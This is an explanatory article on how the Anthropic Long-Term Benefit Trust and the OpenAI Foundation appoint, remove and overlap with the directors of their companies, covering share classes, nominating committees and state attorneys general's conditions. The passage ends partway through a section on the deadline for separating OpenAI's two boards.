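# Term structures and turnover rules of the bodies that govern frontier AI companies

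## The governing bodies and the purpose of terms and turnover rules

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, but two frontier AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each given much of that power to a second body outside ordinary shareholder voting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect and remove a majority of its directors. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the operating company.

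Both companies say the purpose is to hold a commercial business to a public mission. Whether that works depends heavily on who sits in the second body, and in ten years the members will probably be different people. The rules on how members get their seats, how long they keep them and who can remove them therefore matter. Several of these rules are new at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The arrangements in its prospectus, the disclosure document for investors, differ from those the company described in 2023.

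### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors sits at the top of a corporation. In the standard arrangement, which Anthropic described when it announced the Trust in 2023, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. Directors mostly stay out of daily business and exert influence mainly through their power to hire and dismiss the chief executive.

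Shareholders normally elect the directors and can remove them. They can also sue directors who breach their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty. Companies often pay directors partly in stock, so a director's wealth tends to rise and fall with the share price. Customers, employees and the general public have none of these ways to influence a board.

A few stockholders may hold most of the power in a young technology company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats in return for the risk they take when they fund a startup, and that they often hold most of the votes. A chief executive at such a company who wants to give up revenue for the sake of caution has to persuade the investors whose money is at stake.

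A *public benefit corporation* loosens this somewhat. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group both have this form under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Anthropic's charter commits it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But the form alone changes what directors may consider, not who can vote them out. Anthropic made this point itself in 2023 and gave it as the reason for going further. The public would have little power over a director who always sided with investors.

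Going further means changing the electorate. Companies can issue shares with unequal rights, and a *special share class* may carry a great many votes and no claim on profits, or the reverse. Anthropic's Class T share carries the right to elect and remove most of the directors and no economic rights at all. OpenAI Group's Class N stock carries the Foundation's governance rights in the same way. (Anthropic has Class N shares too, but those are simply shares without general voting rights.)

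A nonprofit, which has no owners, holds OpenAI's special share, and a *Delaware purpose trust* holds Anthropic's. Trustees of an ordinary trust manage property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue them if they do it badly. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, which leaves open who would sue. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Delaware's statute lets a trust agreement name enforcers. Anthropic's agreement names the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. Neither the company nor these stockholders represent the public, which the Trust exists to benefit.

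In a *self-perpetuating body*, the sitting members choose their own successors, as is common in nonprofits without voting members. Morley and colleagues compare the Trust in this respect to a hospital board. Anthropic picked the first trustees and has since said that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. Under this arrangement, investors don't choose the members, and no outside electorate can vote them out if they do a poor job.

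### Two chains of control

Anthropic's trustees choose their fellow trustees, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and any removal for one of the Trust's four seats. Through the Class T share, the trustees also elect and remove most of the company's directors (four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The full board hires and dismisses the chief executive, currently Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

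The trustees therefore have no direct power over the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes from the same filing. To remove him, they would have to persuade a majority of the directors or replace directors until a majority agreed. That takes time, willing candidates and filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant shortly before the listing. This left three directors from the Trust and three from other shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie, so the Trust temporarily lacked the majority that its four seats would give it.

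OpenAI's chain has the same number of links. The Foundation's directors appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the OpenAI Group board and can replace them at any time. It owns only about 26% of the business, so its control comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, only the Foundation can appoint these directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive.

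OpenAI's governing bodies are less separate than Anthropic's. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Altman, the chief executive, is a director of the Foundation, so he helps choose the people who can dismiss him.

These chains of legal power can fail in practice. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Three days later, as Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November he was back and a new board was in place. The employees had no vote on the board's membership, but they could leave, and the company would have been worth little without them.

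### Terms, term limits and removal

A *term* is the length of one appointment. A *term limit* caps the number of terms or years one person may serve. A short term can be less strict than it looks, because someone on one-year terms with no limit may be reappointed for thirty years. Someone on a single, non-renewable six-year term must leave when it ends.

Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust said that trustees served one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explain that the short terms were meant to subject trustees to frequent re-evaluation by their peers. With terms this short, whoever votes on renewal has something close to a power of removal, which they can use once a year without giving a reason.

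Removal *without cause* needs no justification, so whoever holds the power can use it over a disagreement or a personal dislike. Removal *with cause* requires a ground such as fraud, serious neglect of duty or incapacity, and the member can usually contest it. For example, a director who votes against releasing a profitable new model because she thinks it is dangerous could be removed for that vote if the rules allow removal without cause. Requiring cause should protect her, because an honest vote is not misconduct.

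In a *staggered board*, the seats fall into groups whose terms end in different years. With three groups and three-year terms, about a third of the seats come up each year, and an outsider who wins every contest still needs two annual elections to get a majority. Companies once widely used staggered boards to defend against hostile takeovers, which are purchases that the target's board opposes. As The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes, large American companies have mostly moved to electing all directors every year, which makes them more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to divide its board into three groups once the founders' special share is gone. A staggered board offers little protection if voters can freely remove directors between elections.

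### Entrenchment and capture

Term and turnover rules exist to prevent two different failures. One is *entrenchment*, in which office-holders stay on or pick like-minded successors because nobody outside the body can replace them. This can happen even when office-holders are just tired, out of date, or sure of a view that no longer fits the facts, and not corrupt.

Critics often cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The brand had a separate board from its parent company, Unilever, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said its members "couldn't easily be removed". Fortune reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months after a dispute in July 2021, and that seven American states withdrew pension money. A fall in the share price over half a year can have several causes, so the figure is a rough measure of what the board cost. Whether the case counts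 as a failure also depends on one's view of the board's job. If the board was meant to put the brand's social mission ahead of Unilever's profits, it was doing roughly what its designers wanted.

*Capture* means that a body comes to serve those it should check, or some outside interest, instead of its stated purpose. Three possible captors matter here, each using different means.

Management can capture a governing body through appointments and information. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. They have a broad right to ask for information, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could raise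 doubts about the trustees' independence. Both seem right to me, since founders who care about the mission will look for people who share their idea of it.

Because investors exert influence through money, trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July. At OpenAI, the concern is about Foundation directors who also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

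An official could use government contracts, investigations or legislation to get a favoured candidate appointed or a troublesome one dropped. Not all official pressure is capture, however. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring, records a charter provision under which the OpenAI Group board may consider only the mission when it decides questions of safety and security. That provision pushes the company towards its stated purpose, though other officials could use the same leverage to push it elsewhere.

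A defence against capture by one group can strengthen another. A founders' majority of the general votes lets them ignore impatient investors, but it also leaves investors with little power to restrain the founders.

### Why the two aims pull apart

A power to remove negligent overseers can also be used against diligent ones. Suppose a company has a council of five overseers who must approve every new product by at least three votes, and the founder appoints them and can remove any of them at will. If two of them stop reading their papers, he can replace both within the week, and nobody becomes entrenched. But if all five are diligent and three intend to vote against a product he wants, he needs to replace only one of the three, and he may not need to replace anyone because they all know he could.

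If the overseers instead served ten-year terms, could be removed only by a court and only for cause, and filled the council's vacancies themselves, the three objectors would be safe from the founder, investors and ministers. The two idlers would be just as safe unless their idleness amounted to serious neglect. Any three members who agreed could also fill each vacancy with someone who shared their views, so their faction could continue after all three had left.

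A compromise does not remove the problem. Suppose the founder appoints one overseer a year for a five-year term and cannot dismiss anyone. He then needs three years to change the majority, whether he wants a docile council or wants to rescue a useless one.

Still, some rules do better than others on both sides of the trade-off. A single nonrenewable term ends every member's service without giving anyone a power of removal, and it spares members from having to please whoever would decide on renewal. Giving the powers of appointment and removal to different parties also helps, because a captor then has to win over both. Other rules do badly on both counts. If the five overseers can expel one another by simple majority, three of them can remove the other two and choose the replacements, and an outsider who has won over those three controls the council permanently.

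Four questions therefore need an answer for each body.

- Who appoints its members?
- For how long do they serve, and how often can they serve again?
- Who can remove them, and on what grounds?
- Who can change the rules?

The last can cancel the other three, because a ten-year term gives little security if somebody can rewrite it next month. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI Group's charter restricts changes that would disproportionately harm the Foundation's rights under its Class N stock. It is harder to check who can change the Trust's terms because, as loops points out, the trust agreement is not public.

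## How Anthropic's trustees and directors are chosen

Anthropic's board of directors picked the first five trustees itself. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described a year of searching and interviewing for thoughtful people of strong character who understood the risks, benefits and likely course of AI. The board settled on:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
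- Kanika Bahl, head of the global health charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair

Anthropic's board appointed the first trustees, who would later choose most of the directors. The board's right to appoint trustees ended with that first group.

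### How a new trustee gets a seat

Since then, new trustees have needed a vote of the trustees already serving. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Management therefore cannot veto an appointment. If the trustees favoured a former regulator whom Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thought hostile to the company, they would have to consult him and consider his objections, but they could still appoint her. If they appointed her without consulting him, they would breach the Trust's documents. Anthropic could presumably sue them, since the trust agreement gives it the right to enforce the terms.

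A right to be heard can still matter a lot. Most trustees have had demanding jobs elsewhere, and the chief executive knows the industry better than they do, so they are likely to take his suggestions and doubts about candidates seriously. A good candidate may also withdraw if she learns that the company doesn't want her.

The formal procedure has stayed the same. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* again reported that the existing trustees made the choice in consultation with Anthropic. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard. His appointment, which CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported on 21 October 2026, came less than a month before the listing.

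The number of votes a candidate needs is unclear because the trust agreement was still unpublished when loops described the company's structure in October 2026. The threshold matters more when seats are empty. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who follows the Trust, counted only three trustees before Stubbs joined: Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. If a simple majority decides, two of them could have chosen the next trustee. Kingston wondered whether investors had reduced the size of the Trust, but the revised prospectus still provides for five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

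### Qualifications and financial interest

Anthropic's registration statement lists four fields in which the trustees should have expertise: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The 2023 announcement listed the same four. The wording describes an intended mix and does not reserve a seat for any one field.

The membership in October 2026 shows how little it restricts who is chosen. Shah's field is global health, Fontaine's national security, Bernanke's economics and Stubbs's physics. Unlike Christiano, none of them has made a career in AI safety. Kingston thinks the trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well and the danger of losing control of AI systems less well, though he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning of that danger. After reading the prospectus, thezvi wrote that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety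 body".

Whether this is a weakness depends on what trustees are for. In 2023 Anthropic expected them to focus mainly on extreme events, for example by making sure the leadership had reason to test new models carefully for catastrophic risks when it might prefer to release first. Specialists are better placed to notice that such a test was poor. Trustees without that training can ask the company for information and resources, but they have to know when to ask, and they may end up relying on the company's own researchers to interpret the answer. But AI safety is a small field, and many specialists have friends or former colleagues at the leading companies. A retired central banker may find it easier to tell a confident chief executive that he is wrong. A mix of both seems better than either alone, and the stated list of fields implies one.

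A firmer rule bars trustees from having any financial stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money from a decision that halved the company's value. This protection has two limits.

First, a person can have a financial interest without owning shares. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the account by Morley and colleagues says whether trustees receive a fee. With one-year terms, a large fee from the company would give trustees a reason to avoid conflict when their terms are up for renewal, though a small fee probably wouldn't.

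Second, the announcement applies the rule to trustees but not to the directors they elect. It does not bar a director chosen by the Trust from owning Anthropic stock. Even if the trustees have no financial interest when they pick a director, the director who then makes the decisions may have one.

### The Class T share

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise, but their main power is to elect and remove directors through the Class T share.

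Only the Trust, which holds the Class T stock, votes on the board's Class T seats, and only the other shareholders vote on the remaining seats. Because the Trust doesn't have to outvote anyone, the number of shares it owns doesn't affect its power, which stayed the same when its 1,000 Class T shares became one. Anthropic combined the shares in September 2026, loops reports. Popular AI warns against adding the Trust's votes to the founders' 50.1% as though they were cast in the same election.

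Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round, and also gave Series C and later investors a board seat of their own. The documents for its first major round, in 2021, had already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. The company used the intervening time to rework the legal design.

According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Each increase came after a certain time or once the company had raised a certain amount. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

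A reader's comment under *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter, quotes the definition of the last step. The final date was the earlier of:

- 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total

According to the same comment, Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, more than twice the threshold. If the board had made its determination by then, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board by July 2025 at the latest. The eight months ran from the board's determination, not from when the money arrived, so the directors in the majority had some influence over when their majority ended.

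Anthropic gave two reasons for the gradual handover. It wanted room to correct an experimental design, and it thought that a young company works best with few overseers, while a mature one affects more people and needs more checks. Both reasons are sensible. The drawback is that the founders and investors kept their majority while they hired the senior staff, signed the largest contracts and set the company's habits. A later board can change these things, but with more difficulty.

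### Who elected whom

The Trust's predecessor was due to elect its first director in 2023, but the Trust's first choice, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post, welcomed his election but asked whether it had happened on schedule.

The table lists the directors in the order they joined. The last column shows how many of the directors in office at the time were chosen by the Trust, not counting empty seats.

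| Director | Joined the board | Elected by | Trust's choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Before May 2024 | Common stockholders | None |
| Daniela Amodei | Before May 2024 | Common stockholders | None |
| Yasmin Razavi | Before May 2024 | Preferred stockholders, who are investors | None |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Before May 2024; left as Kreps joined | Not the Trust | None |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | The Trust | 1 of 4 |
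| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | The Trust | 2 of 5 |
| Chris Liddell | 13 February 2026 | Probably the Trust | 3 of 6 |
| Vas Narasimhan | 14 April 2026 | The Trust | 4 of 7 |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of the board. This met the four-year promise with more than a year to spare, but came at least nine months after the Trust probably gained the right to a majority under the funding milestone. The delay may simply reflect a careful search. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May.

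The entry for Liddell, a former Trump White House official, is uncertain because Anthropic did not announce who elected him. According to loops, it must have been the Trust, because the charter gave the common stockholders two seats, the preferred stockholders one, and the Trust the rest. The Amodeis filled the two common seats and Razavi filled the preferred one. Kingston at first agreed, but then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's choices.

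The evidence suggests that Daniela Amodei was not a Trust appointee all along. If she had been, she, Kreps and Hastings would have given the Trust's appointees three of the five board seats in May 2025, and a Trust-appointed majority would not have been news in April 2026. The prospectus also lists her among the directors whom the Trust does not elect, though this is not quite conclusive because a director can move from one kind of seat to another.

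The board also grew from five seats to seven. In May 2025 the two Amodeis, Razavi and two directors chosen by the Trust filled all five seats. One of the first three would have had to leave for the Trust to fill three of the five seats. Adding two seats gave the Trust its majority without removing a director, but the Trust then needed four directors for a majority instead of three.

Anthropic has published no list of qualifications for these directors, but the reasons given at each appointment suggest what the trustees want. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah cites Hastings's experience as a leader, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings co-founded Netflix, had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, and had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity.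 Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic stressed his experience of bringing more than 35 medicines through one of the most heavily regulated industries. Both men know how large organisations work, but neither comes from AI safety research. Critics of the Trust have complained about this gap both on the board and among the trustees.

### The board after the listing

The board still has seven seats now that Anthropic is a public company. The Trust elects four directors through the Class T share, and the holders of the founders' Class F share and the ordinary Class A shares together elect the other three. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which drew on a draft of the prospectus, reported that these three would be Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one person the company had not yet named.

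The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes in these three elections, so the founders decide all of them if a majority of the founders agree. Investors can vote, but they can no longer fill any seat on their own. This reverses part of the 2023 plan, in which Anthropic created the investors' seat so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future".

Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold three of the four Class T seats. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up the committee on safety and risk. The Trust therefore probably chose both members of the board committee whose work is closest to its own purpose.

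The vacancy in the fourth Class T seat did not conflict with the registration statement, which promises the Trust a majority of the *authorised* members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

### The fourth seat and the nominating committee

HeadTopics reported that, for one of the Trust's four seats, the Trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee (the directors who look for and vet board candidates) to fill or empty the seat. This is presumably why thezvi calls that seat "trickier" than the other three.

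The Trust can therefore fill three of the seven seats on its own. Its majority depends on the fourth, where it shares the decision, so the membership of the nominating committee matters.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control a company's nominations. Executives do not count as independent, because the board is supposed to supervise them. But Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the voting power in director elections. The reasoning is that such a holder can choose the board whatever a committee recommends. Reuters reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is the company's president, co-founder and board chair, and the chief executive's sister.

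Because the Trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic is exempt from the rule that would keep executives off the nominating committee. That committee can then block the director who would complete the Trust's majority.

If the trustees conclude that the chief executive must be removed, they can fill three seats with people who agree, but they need a fourth vote. It has to come from the director whom the committee approved or from one of the three directors elected with the founders' votes, two of whom are the chief executive and his sister. If the committee-approved director disagrees with the trustees, they cannot replace him without going back to the committee. The board might be able to change the committee's membership, since boards usually appoint their own committees, but that would also take four votes.

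Daniela Amodei may not be able to block a candidate alone, depending on how many others sit on the committee and how they vote. The fourth director may also be quite independent once in office, whoever approved the appointment. The rule therefore does not give the founders control of the board, but it does mean that the Trust cannot be sure of a majority for anything the committee's members strongly oppose.

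There is a reasonable case for requiring a second consent. Without it, a handful of trustees whom no outsider can vote out could by themselves install a majority of the board of a company whose expected value Reuters put at $1.5 trillion. If a faction or outside interest gained control of the Trust, the committee could block its choices. But a committee made up only of independent directors would offer the same protection without giving an executive a vote on who supervises her.

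### How far outsiders can check the Trust's independence

Anthropic calls the Trust an independent body, and on paper much of this is true. The trustees own no part of the company, elect their fellow trustees, and can elect three directors without anyone's permission. But the published accounts identify only who decides and whom they must consult, not who proposed the person chosen, how many others the trustees considered, or whether the company first suggested the candidate.

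The phrase "in consultation with Anthropic" leaves open who draws up the shortlist, and whoever does can settle much of the outcome. If Anthropic's executives supplied five names and the trustees freely picked one, the trustees would have followed every rule, but management would still have shaped the result. If the trustees ran their own search and asked the chief executive for his view at the end, he would have much less influence.

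The appointment announcements are weak evidence of whether the Trust is independent of management. Daniela Amodei praised Hastings and Narasimhan when they joined the board, and Cuéllar and Bernanke when they joined the Trust. Companies nearly always welcome their new overseers, so such praise is to be expected whether the Trust is independent or compliant. An appointment that management had openly opposed would be much stronger evidence of independence. The absence of one proves little, because trustees and managers who share a mission will often like the same people.

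Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving, and he has been chair throughout. Anthropic's board chose him, and he has been in office for every later selection. The series of selections that led to a newcomer such as Stubbs therefore began with the company, though the link weakens with each new trustee.

The trust agreement would show how many votes a new trustee needs and whether the duty to consult also covers the renewal of sitting trustees. The "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the charter may matter even more. A voting agreement is a contract about how shareholders will use their votes, and loops infers from the charter's wording that the Trust is a party to this one. If it requires the Trust to elect particular people, or people whom somebody else names, the trustees would have to comply even if they preferred another candidate. Both documents were unpublished in October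 2026, though loops thought the listing might lead to their release.

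## How OpenAI's directors are chosen

The OpenAI Foundation's directors elect their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and no outside group has a vote in the Foundation's elections. The Foundation's directors also choose every member of OpenAI Group's board, whereas voters other than the trustees choose three of Anthropic's seven directors.

OpenAI's description of its structure lists the Foundation's directors but doesn't include the number of votes needed to elect a new one. A prospectus may provide such details. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had submitted a draft confidentially, which lets a company get the regulator's comments before investors see the document. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, wrote that OpenAI could list in 2027. Until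 OpenAI publishes its filing, the best public evidence on the rules is what it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

### The rebuilding of the board after 2023

The present board grew out of the settlement that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive in November 2023, days after the previous board had dismissed him. OpenAI announced his return together with a new board of three:

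- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair
- Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary
- Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and had sat on the previous board

The outgoing directors formally chose their replacements, but they were negotiating while most of the staff threatened to leave, so Altman probably had a good deal of influence over who would supervise him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman, If They Want to Be* called the newcomers "big fans of Altman". That is a journalist's impression, though Altman would hardly have agreed to return under a hostile chair.

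Gizmodo also reported that Taylor would soon appoint the other members and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would get a non-voting seat. Legally, a board makes such appointments collectively, but if a simple majority of the three members was enough, Taylor would have needed only one colleague to agree.

By March 2024 the board had seven members, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). The four additions were Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Three more directors joined over the following ten months. The last was the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose appointment was reported on 14 January 2025 in Xinhua's *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2025).

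D'Angelo is the only director left from the group that dismissed Altman (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Altman has had a vote on every appointment since he rejoined the board. Unless he abstained, he took part in choosing six of his ten current colleagues on the Foundation's board. One vote among seven or more rarely decides the outcome, but a chief executive who works with the candidates and knows the industry can have influence beyond his own vote.

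### The Foundation's powers over OpenAI Group

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after news of that plan. OpenAI changed course after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the revised plan, which took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit kept control through OpenAI's Class N stock.

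Bonta's terms and Jennings's conditions both gave the Foundation the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and a power to remove them. Bonta's terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, dated 27 October 2025. Jennings attached her conditions to a formal statement that she would not object, and her office summarised them the next day.

The California Attorney General's memorandum also lists what OpenAI Group may do only with the Foundation's prior written approval:

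- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the part of its charter that states the mission
- agree to or complete a sale of the company, or of material assets of the business as a whole
- issue more Class N stock
- issue or create shares that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, for example those it issues in an acquisition
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that would disproportionately harm the Foundation's Class N rights

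Most of these protect the Foundation's control from dilution. Without the fifth, for example, OpenAI Group could create a new class of voting shares and sell them to investors, who might then claim a part in choosing the board.

The exception for Class B shares is odd because the Foundation alone appoints the directors, which seems to leave Class B holders no election to vote in. One explanation is that they can vote to remove directors, since Delaware law generally gives that right to shares that vote in director elections. This would fit Not For Private Gain's point that the Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive.

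The six acts do not include listing on a stock market, setting budgets or choosing the chief executive. OpenAI Group's board decides the last two. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to sell the public a new class of shares with votes on directors, but perhaps not to sell shares without such votes. The detailed contracts behind the memorandum may add other acts to the list.

All these rights last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock, so its directors could end the Foundation's control if they could reconcile this with their legal duty to the mission. They would probably have to tell California's attorney general first, because the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

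### Independence and notice

California required a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. By OpenAI's own classification of its directors, OpenAI Group easily meets this requirement. In June 2026 the company described every Foundation director except Altman as independent, and all but one of those directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

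The weakness of the independence test is that OpenAI Group's directors decide whether a fellow director's other interests matter. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI start-up. Ogunlesi founded Global Infrastructure Partners, and AI companies need enormous amounts of infrastructure. Neither fact shows that the director's judgment is compromised. The test also covers only independence from the company's management, not from its board, so someone can pass it and still sit on both boards.

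OpenAI's rule on committees is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI Group must have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, and only independent directors may sit on them. Altman therefore cannot join the nominating committee, while Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's. If OpenAI Group went public, it would probably qualify for the controlled-company exemption that Anthropic used, but its agreement with California would still bar executives from these committees.

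Neither attorney general approves new directors. California's 21-day notice covers:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to its mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The Foundation can add or replace directors on either board without telling the state in advance, but Delaware does get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Delaware's summary does not define that phrase. Replacing most of a board would presumably count, but adding one director might not.

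Three weeks' notice gives the California attorney general less power than a veto would, but enough time to investigate and go to court. The notice must contain all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent.

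This gives OpenAI a public enforcer, which Anthropic's Trust lacks. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and Jennings's office takes OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity. She is an elected official with many other duties, so she is unlikely to follow every board decision closely, but she has no investment to protect. Neither state can use its powers to choose a replacement director.

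### Who sits on the two boards

The table shows the Foundation's board at the start of October 2026. An observer may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

| Foundation director | Background | Joined | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Runs the AI start-up Sierra | November 2023 | Chair |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Before November 2023 | Director |
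| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Rejoined March 2024 | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Heads machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Observer |
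| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded Global Infrastructure Partners | January 2025 | Director |
| David Vélez | Founded and runs the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Director |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY | July 2026 | Director |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | September 2026 | Observer |

All nine of OpenAI Group's directors therefore also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board. Taylor chairs both boards.

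The overlap at the restructuring on 28 October 2025 was probably eight of nine directors. The usual figure, seven of eight, fits the board only after Summers left, and Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025) reported his resignation on 19 November.

The OpenAI Foundation appointed the newest members, Vélez and Vince, to both boards at once and stressed their experience of running large financial institutions. Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, he will chair the audit committee, and OpenAI chose the two men with a stock market listing in mind. Their experience suits directors of a company that is about to sell shares to the public, but it is less obviously what a charity needs in order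 to supervise that company.

Christiano's appointment looks more like an attempt to strengthen that supervision. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. This should stop him judging OpenAI's models for the government, although he still advises an agency that deals with the company he helps to oversee.

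### The deadline for separating the boards

Both states gave OpenAI a year to reduce the overlap slightly, but they worded the requirement differently. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides that chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. ("NFP" is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

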